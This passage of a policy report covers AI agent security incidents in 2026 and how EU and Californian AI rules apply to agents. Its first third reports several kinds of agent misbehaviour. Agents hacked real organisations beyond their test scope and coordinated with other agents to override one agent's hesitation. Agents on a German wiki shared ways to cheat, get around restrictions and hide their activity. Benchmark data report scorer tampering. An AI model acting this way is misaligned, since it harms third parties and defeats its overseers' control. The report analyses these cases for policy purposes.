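The design of the test probably contributed. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. A human tester would at some point have reported that a problem seemed impossible and stopped. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on the unsolved problems, and that some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort.

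The message board also made the agents more dangerous as a group than they would have been alone. Some looked for ways in while others coordinated, and discoveries spread quickly. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents trusting goals from other agents when they should not. A model that behaves well when tested alone may therefore behave worse in a group.

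### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, and it found six in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents at three organisations, one fewer than Mascellino counted two months later. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment.

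Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is only partly convincing, because the models' reasoning shows that they sometimes had good evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the systems were real, but it did not stop for that reason.
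- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that it had never targeted.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

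The research model was the newest of the three, so Anthropic's later models may behave better. The company rightly cautions that three uncontrolled cases are not enough to show this.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access. The partner was again Irregular, and The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). The same contractor was involved in tests that went wrong at two competing developers. A regulator that looked at each developer separately could easily miss such a common cause.

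### The German wiki

Outside researchers uncovered the next case. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, were searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

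The activity began in May and lasted about two months. The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down.

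OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning its models had not followed human intentions. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Researchers soon found traces of agents on at least ten more sites. According to Reuters, these included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high-school teacher had set up in 2008.

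The damage was small. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that such behaviour may not be confined to security testing. The name of one backup page referred to US construction wages, which suggests that at least some of the agents were working on something more ordinary than hacking tests.

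### How often agents misbehave

Almost everything known about the intrusions at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta comes from the companies involved or from researchers they let in, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. AISI counts a run as cheating if a model goes beyond the scope of its task or breaks the rules. It did not prompt any model to cheat, but all five frontier models in its cyber tests tried to, at rates of 8% to 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than its intended target.

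*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December, Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks rather than hacking problems. It ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeated each variant five times, and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table takes some rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and others from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on the same tests by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

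| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This fits the earlier evidence that open-weight developers catch up on capabilities sooner than on safeguards.

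Even a low rate can produce many incidents. If a model cheated in 0.8% of tasks, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a day would have about 80 cases a day. Gray Swan's scenarios presumably offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work, so the real number would probably be lower. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would push the real number up. The tracker also covers only released models, while the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one.

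Most misbehaviour in everyday use seems to be minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports that users posted publicly. About 79% describe either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Unauthorised access occurs in 237 reports. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model classified them, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than an edit that went slightly beyond what they asked for.

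There have almost certainly been more intrusions than are publicly known. Anthropic found its cases only because it went back and looked for them, and other developers may not have done so. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users.

The known intrusions are also unrepresentative. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their models could hack, so they had switched off some of the safeguards used in their public products. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues against calling the July agents uncontrollable, because people had trained them to find security weaknesses, given them a hacking test and removed some of the protections. That description is fair for the Hugging Face case but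 fits the German wiki less well.

Open-weight models, though, can realistically be run without safeguards, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has already caught up in hacking tests with Mythos 5, which carried out one of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, got in with basic techniques, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

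## How long AI rules take to make

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July 2026. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate and fine their developers 22 days later, on 2 August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. EU politicians had agreed on the law granting that power in December 2023. Critics who call AI rules too slow can point to these dates, but the dates alone don't show that faster rules would have helped, or which part of the delay was to blame.

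### The argument that rules are too slow

The complaint is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread within months from the companies that first develop them to almost anyone.
2. Governments take years to turn a concern about AI into a duty they can enforce.
3. A rule can manage a risk only if it is enforceable before the capability spreads.
4. Each new capability needs a new rule.

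If all four premises are true, rules will always arrive too late. Critics rarely state the last one, but the argument fails without it, because one early law could then cover later capabilities.

Evidence on open-weight models supports the claim that capabilities spread within months. For hacking, the lag is about four to seven months. "Almost anyone" is an exaggeration, because the best open-weight models need data-centre chips that most people would have to rent.

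Not every new AI capability needs a new rule. SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic risks already covers each new frontier model, and the EU's extra duties for the most capable models also refer to broad risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among them. Laws may still need updating, because their definitions and thresholds can go out of date even when their duties do not.

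Whether a rule must come before a capability spreads depends on who has to follow it. Rules for developers become much less effective once a model's weights are public. But laws against hacking apply whichever model the hacker uses, and a government can still require power companies to protect their systems. These rules are weaker where attackers are anonymous or live abroad, so they replace only part of what a developer could have done.

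How long governments really take is a matter of record, and the record differs a lot between Brussels and Sacramento.

### The EU AI Act

EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems in October 2020, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents member states' governments, then had to agree on the text. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023.

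Negotiators from both sides first met on the day of Parliament's vote. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* records four rounds of talks between June and October 2023, which dealt with some of the less controversial parts. The last round took three days, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

The law changed a great deal before it was finished. The Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Six months later, Parliament proposed a layered approach that covered the models behind products like ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. If the EU had finished the law in 18 months, it would probably have had to start again almost immediately. The slower timing was luck more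 than foresight, but it suggests that a faster law isn't always better.

After the deal, the Act went through votes, legal checks, signing and publication, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties on new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for another year. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office spent that year supporting companies, receiving information from them and discussing technical compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

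Getting from proposal to enforcement took five years and three months. Almost exactly half of that time came after the December 2023 deal, by which time the main arguments over content had ended.

### The Omnibus delay

The Act's rules for high-risk AI took longer still. They cover stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in products a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

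Under the Commission's plan, the duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the Council both refused to make the start date depend on that confirmation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They made the latest possible dates the fixed start dates, as the technology industry association CCIA Europe had asked. This gave companies certainty, but it also meant the duties could not start earlier if the tools were ready sooner.

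The postponement is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official reasons, which are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. It does not list AI progress as a reason. In 2024 the EU set a deadline that its own institutions and standards bodies then failed to prepare for.

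Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time. She objects that the high-risk rules demand too much, so starting them sooner would not satisfy her. Industry groups mostly welcomed the delay, though the telecoms associations wanted a longer one. The European consumer organisation BEUC was among those who objected to the delay. Raposo and the lawyers who advise companies seem to agree that the extension does not materially reduce the work companies must do, a point made in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

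The Omnibus is also good evidence that the EU can legislate quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move. The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. In that time, legislators also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images, which was not among the main changes the Commission had proposed.

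Moving quickly meant less scrutiny of the changes. Niestadt reports that the Commission's consultations were quite brief and that it carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Some people with an interest in the law did not agree that they were technical.

For the risks in this year's agent incidents, the delay matters less than the headlines suggested, because it did not change the duties on general-purpose models. It matters more for an agent that a company uses to screen job applicants or run part of a power grid.

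### California's two bills

California moved faster, but a veto delayed its rules by a year. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down.

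Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in late August. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept a focus on transparency but dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement.

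The veto looked worse after the Hugging Face intrusion. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by "very roughly" two years. The dates support a gap of one year for transparency duties, but two years is more plausible for audits, which SB 53 does not require and Illinois will not require until 2028. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, but he wrote the bill, and nobody can check how regulators or courts would have interpreted it.

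Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna would rather regulate AI at the federal level, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so in practice the choice in 2024 was between a state law and no law.

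### Which delays were avoidable

The table separates the time that each government spent on different things.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Type of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: leaders' request to Commission proposal | October 2020 to April 2021 | 7 | Drafting |
| EU: member states settle the Council's position | April 2021 to December 2022 | 19 | Bargaining |
| EU: Parliament settles its position | December 2022 to June 2023 | 6 | Bargaining |
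| EU: Parliament and Council negotiate | June to December 2023 | 6 | Bargaining |
| EU: votes, legal checks and publication | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 | Formalities |
| EU: no duties yet on general-purpose models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 | Grace period |
| EU: duties on general-purpose models without enforcement | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 | Grace period |
| EU: postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 | Deliberate delay |
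| California: SB 1047, introduction to veto | February to September 2024 | 8 | Bargaining |
| California: veto to signing of SB 53 | September 2024 to September 2025 | 12 | Deliberate delay, then new bargaining |
| California: signing of SB 53 to start date | September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 | Grace period |

Some bargaining is unavoidable in a democracy, and a union of 27 countries needs more of it. In this case, it also improved the EU's law. The time spent on formalities after a deal is harder to defend. The EU took almost eight months to get from a deal on the AI Act to a law in force, but less than three for the Omnibus. The Act is much longer, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

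Grace periods vary too much to depend only on how long companies need. California gave developers three months after the governor signed its law. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar duties, gives them just over a year, from its signing on 19 December 2025 to 1 January 2027. Three months was feasible in California partly because the major developers already had safety frameworks. New York also has to set up an office to oversee developers, but a developer that had to comply in California by January 2026 hardly needed another year to do much the same for New York.

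The grace periods may have mattered in 2026. If the EU had allowed one year between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement, instead of two, the AI Office would have had its powers from August 2025, eight months before the earliest known intrusion, which Anthropic dates to April 2026. But an earlier start would not have settled whether the law's powers cover a developer's internal tests.

The premise that AI rules take years to make is true of the EU but only partly true of the American states. SB 53 took just under 12 months from its introduction as a bill to taking effect, and the RAISE Act will have taken 22. Even SB 53 took longer than hacking ability takes to spread to open-weight models.

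### What a year of waiting amounts to

How much a delay matters depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. Two earlier figures give a rough idea of the pace: the four-month open-weight lag and METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the length of task an agent can complete.

For a year from August 2025, the EU had duties on general-purpose models but no power to enforce them. With a four-month lag, open-weight developers could in principle catch up with the frontier three times in that year, each time matching the level it had reached four months earlier, before the AI Office could issue a fine. The length of tasks that agents can handle would also double 3.3 times, which is about a tenfold increase. An agent that could handle one-hour tasks at the start of the year would have a successor that could handle ten-hour tasks at the end.

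Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. That wait of about 18 months is long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

| Wait | Months | Four-month lags | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: signing of SB 53 to start date | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| EU: general-purpose duties without enforcement | 12 | 3 | 3.3 | 10 times |
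| EU: postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 | 4 | 4.4 | 22 times |
| Illinois: signing to first audits | 18 | 4.5 | 5 | 32 times |

These multiples measure task length, not risk, and an agent that can work ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. The harm it can do also depends on what it can access, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves. Risk may not rise smoothly with task length either. Anthropic's models broke into real systems with basic techniques, so agents may already be capable enough to harm poorly defended targets, and further doublings would add little risk for them. Against a well-defended bank, one more doubling might let an attack succeed that would otherwise stall.

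The trend may not hold either. The rise from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling time nearer 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If doublings took 7.2 months from now on because developers ran short of chips or money, the increase during Illinois's wait would be less than sixfold. Progress could also speed up if AI took over more of AI research.

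Even sixfold growth would be a problem for a law that named particular abilities or required particular tests. It is less of a problem for a duty to assess each new model, because that duty applies to new models in 2028 as well as in 2026. The main loss during a grace period is oversight of the models that developers build and release before it ends.

### When society changes more slowly than AI

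Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but reject the assumption that legislators are racing against them. They argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors that already worked.

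If organisations take years to adopt AI, the open-weight lag is the wrong measure of whether many AI rules will arrive in time. An automated hiring system harms applicants only after employers have bought it, connected it to their records and started to trust it. A rule that takes three years to make can still arrive in time if employers take five years to reach that point. The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties is then less alarming, but it isn't harmless, because some employers already use such systems.

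The argument is much weaker for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A hacker needs only one capable agent and somewhere to run it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a single company's test, and Hugging Face did not have to adopt anything for them to get in. Attackers also face some organisational limits, since a criminal gang that encrypts a hospital's files still has to collect and launder the ransom. But the slow institutions are mostly the defenders, and their slowness makes the harm worse. A hospital may need weeks to approve and install a security fix, and in that time an attacker with GLM-5.3 may turn the fix into a working attack.

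Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to make resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing AI risk. They accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time. They do not use their argument to defend slow regulation, but they disagree with the "too slow" argument over how much a faster law aimed at developers could achieve.

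### The risk of acting too early

A different reply is that a fast rule may lock in the wrong practice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who respond too early risk entrenching policies that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma that emphasizes evidence.

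Legislators soon regretted one early duty in the AI Act. From February 2025, the Act required companies that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Seventeen months later, the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such literacy. The Commission had estimated that removing the original obligation would save companies €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum savings it expected from the whole package. The mistake was expensive, but the EU fixed it fairly quickly. The risk of entrenchment is greater where companies have built products, contracts or whole compliance departments around a rule and then lobby to keep it.

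SB 53 is an attempt to escape the dilemma. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the means to check what they say. That evidence can inform stricter rules later. This approach seems right as far as it goes, because a duty to test models and report the results is much less likely to entrench a bad practice than a duty to use one particular safeguard, and it produces information that legislators lack. The dilemma is therefore a poor reason to have no early rules, though it is a reason to be careful about what they require.

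But the approach works only if the important evidence reaches the government. A California official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face intrusion had not met SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Waiting is also riskier when a system can do harm without being widely used. Legislators can watch hiring software spread for a year or two, study its mistakes and still regulate most of its eventual users. With an AI agent that can attack computer networks, the first convincing evidence of the danger may be a successful attack, and the model's weights may be public by then.

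### Faster instruments than statutes

Governments also have tools that are faster than passing a new law. The quickest so far, the White House accord, came 70 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, shortly before the duties it helps companies meet took effect.

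These tools are fast partly because they bind companies less. The Omnibus recitals acknowledge that the EU's codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that following one, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A code is still useful to companies that sign it, but declining to sign is not illegal.

Delegated powers let an executive body fill in or amend parts of a law without a new act. In theory, this produces binding rules quickly, but in practice it can also be slow. The Omnibus requires the Commission to use such a power to write AI safety requirements for machinery, and those requirements need not apply until August 2028. Delegation spares Parliament and the Council from negotiating every detail, but someone still has to work out what the rules should be.

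The faster tools look promising for accidents at the frontier because so few companies are involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models carried out the known intrusions, have signed the accord. Moonshot and Z.ai have not, and people who download their models have made no such commitment. A voluntary commitment also doesn't stop a signatory's competitor from publishing a model with similar abilities a few months later.

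Even a government in a hurry has little time to make rules before hacking ability becomes widely available. The Omnibus took eight months under a deadline, and SB 53 took almost nine from introduction to signature. Both took longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up. A legislature that starts work when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability will probably finish after the weights of a comparable model are public, so any duty meant to apply before then has to be in force already.

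## Which models and agents the rules cover

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a publicly available model and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. That difference can determine whether the EU's AI Act applies, because many of its duties depend on a company putting a model on the market. Whether California's SB 53 applies depends more on how much computation a developer used and how much money it makes. Either law can take effect in time and still fail to cover the model or company that causes the harm.

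### Training compute

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate a large training run's computation before it starts. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

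The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be subject to the EU's extra duties but none of California's.

Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with an estimated 86 times less computation. If a developer achieved the same reduction relative to a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, its model would need about 6 × 10^24 and fall below both thresholds.

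Distillation makes the count even less reliable. Under the Commission's guidance, a developer that trains on another model's answers must count the computation that produced those answers, unless the answers are public. It does not have to count the computation that trained the other model. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers therefore benefits from Anthropic's training run without adding that run to its own total.

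The EU can avoid this problem because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so this power is well suited to agents. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to legislators.

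Someone still has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it. Providers below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission, so it may learn of an efficient open-weight model only after the weights are public.

### Developer revenue

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

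Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. The act's civil penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its reporting duties would not be fined under it.

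The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could pay for a frontier training run and still count as small. A company whose sales rose sharply in January would not count as large until the following January.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the California and New York laws as shifting the test for coverage from the technology to the developer. They warn that this may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. I agree with the warning, but the description is only partly accurate for California, where a company has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue, until it trains a large enough model.

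### Placing on the market

Under the EU's AI Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Publishing weights for free can count. The Commission also counts internal use if that use is essential to a product or service the company offers to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. The Act does not cover models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development.

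Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Act covers OpenAI's research model, because the answer may depend on unpublished details of its training. If OpenAI used the model purely for research, the company could argue that the Act never applied to it. But the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the first stage of training, as a single model. If the research model came from the same run as a model OpenAI already sold in Europe, it would legally be a version of that model, and OpenAI would have the same duties for both.

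As a side effect, the single-model rule may give some new releases extra time to comply. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, and the Commission accepts that this deadline may also apply to a new release if it descends from an older pre-training run. A developer could therefore release a much better agent in 2026 and still treat the model behind it as one from early 2025.

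SB 53 covers unreleased models more directly. A large developer's safety framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the public report on a new model can wait until deployment, and giving the model to an outside tester does not count as deployment.

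The weakness of California's law is that it requires developers to assess and reduce only catastrophic risks. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The act would cover the model that led the Hugging Face intrusion, but nothing publicly known about that attack comes close to these thresholds.

### Intended use

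The AI Act's other main trigger for obligations is a system's purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas. While preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations.

It can be hard to tell whether a use is on the list. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify almost 40% of 106 uses of AI. One of their own examples is an agent that trains a company's staff, which may or may not count as vocational education.

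An agent that can do almost any office job is harder to classify, because the customer decides what it does. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same documents suggest that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Without this rule, a company could advertise an agent that runs a whole personnel department and forbid hiring decisions in the small print to avoid the high-risk classification. But the rule might also cover ordinary office assistants whose providers never thought about hiring.

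A customer can also take on a provider's duties by changing what an agent is for. Since the Omnibus amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. This gives cautious providers a reason to forbid such changes, and a customer that makes one anyway takes on the legal duties without the information it needs to meet them.

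### How well the AI Act fits agents

The Act does not define an AI agent, but the Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) agrees, and considers the lack of a separate category deliberate, since a broad definition does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. It explains that the law regulates the model and the agent separately, so two companies may have duties for the same product. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework written specifically for agents, which Singapore released in January 2026.

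Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents, but object that it assumes a product has clear boundaries, its risks stay fairly stable after release, and responsibility for it is clearly divided. An agent's abilities depend on the tools and passwords its user provides, so the product the developer tested may differ a lot from the one a customer runs. An agent that remembers past work may also behave differently after six months, even without an update. Responsibility is hard to assign when the model's developer knows its weaknesses, another company chooses the tools, and only the customer knows what the agent is used for.

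This criticism is weaker for the rules on the most capable models. The Commission points out in its guidance that providers of these models must consider how a model behaves as an agent. By Gardhouse and colleagues' own account, the Code of Practice calls for providers to test models with tools, look for collusion with other AI systems and keep monitoring after release. These measures go well beyond a single inspection of an isolated product. However, the Commission concedes that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary".

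The criticism fits the high-risk rules better, which require providers to design systems that a person can supervise and stop safely. Stopping an agent does little good once it has sent a confidential file to a stranger. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must specify oversight measures but customers are not clearly obliged to carry them out. The Commission tells customers in its guidance that they should. Customers would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading, but the disagreement shows that a basic duty is still uncertain.

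Nannini and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion about agents that change during use. They believe a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. The Act covers such an agent and would in effect ban it, at least until someone finds a way to trace the changes.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" its foundational flaw, because an agent chooses its own steps toward a goal. This seems too strong. A hiring agent's purpose is still hiring, however it ranks the candidates, and the law can hold its provider to that purpose.

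But the argument is right that the rules have a limit. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the goal, which the user sets, and the means, which the agent chooses. The list of high-risk uses classifies agents mostly by their goals, but the harm in 2026 came mostly from the means they chose. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company in pursuit of a permitted goal, solving test problems. The model rules are more useful here, because they require providers of the most capable models to assess loss of control and cyber offence whatever the user's goal.

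### Four cases

The table shows how both laws apply to four typical cases, on the assumption that the frontier lab is a large developer whose models exceed both compute thresholds.

| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that a frontier lab sells | Lab: systemic-risk duties for the model; transparency duties for the agent | Lab: safety framework, public report on the model, incident reports. Customer: none |
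| The same lab's unreleased internal model | Lab: systemic-risk duties if the model is a version of one on the market or its internal use counts as placing it there; possibly none if it is only for research | Lab: framework covering internal use, risk summaries to the state, incident reports |
| Agent that a small firm builds on a downloaded open-weight model | Firm: transparency duties, plus high-risk duties for a listed use. Model's developer: general-purpose duties, with extra ones if it poses systemic risk | Firm: none. Model's developer: duties if its training exceeded 10^26 operations |
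| Hiring agent | Vendor and employer: high-risk duties from December 2027 | Usually none |

The rules cover the coding agent best. Nannini and colleagues do not class coding agents as high-risk by default, but the lab's duties for the underlying model still apply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, may also apply if the agent's code goes into such a product. A customer that gives the agent too much access to its servers has few duties under either AI law.

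It is easier to tell whether California's rules cover the internal model than whether the EU's do. A regulator in California would only need to know how much computation went into the model and how much the lab earned, while a European regulator would first have to establish how the model was related to others and what the lab used it for.

Both laws are weakest in their coverage of small firms. Under the Commission's guidance, a firm that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations, far more than most small firms could carry out.

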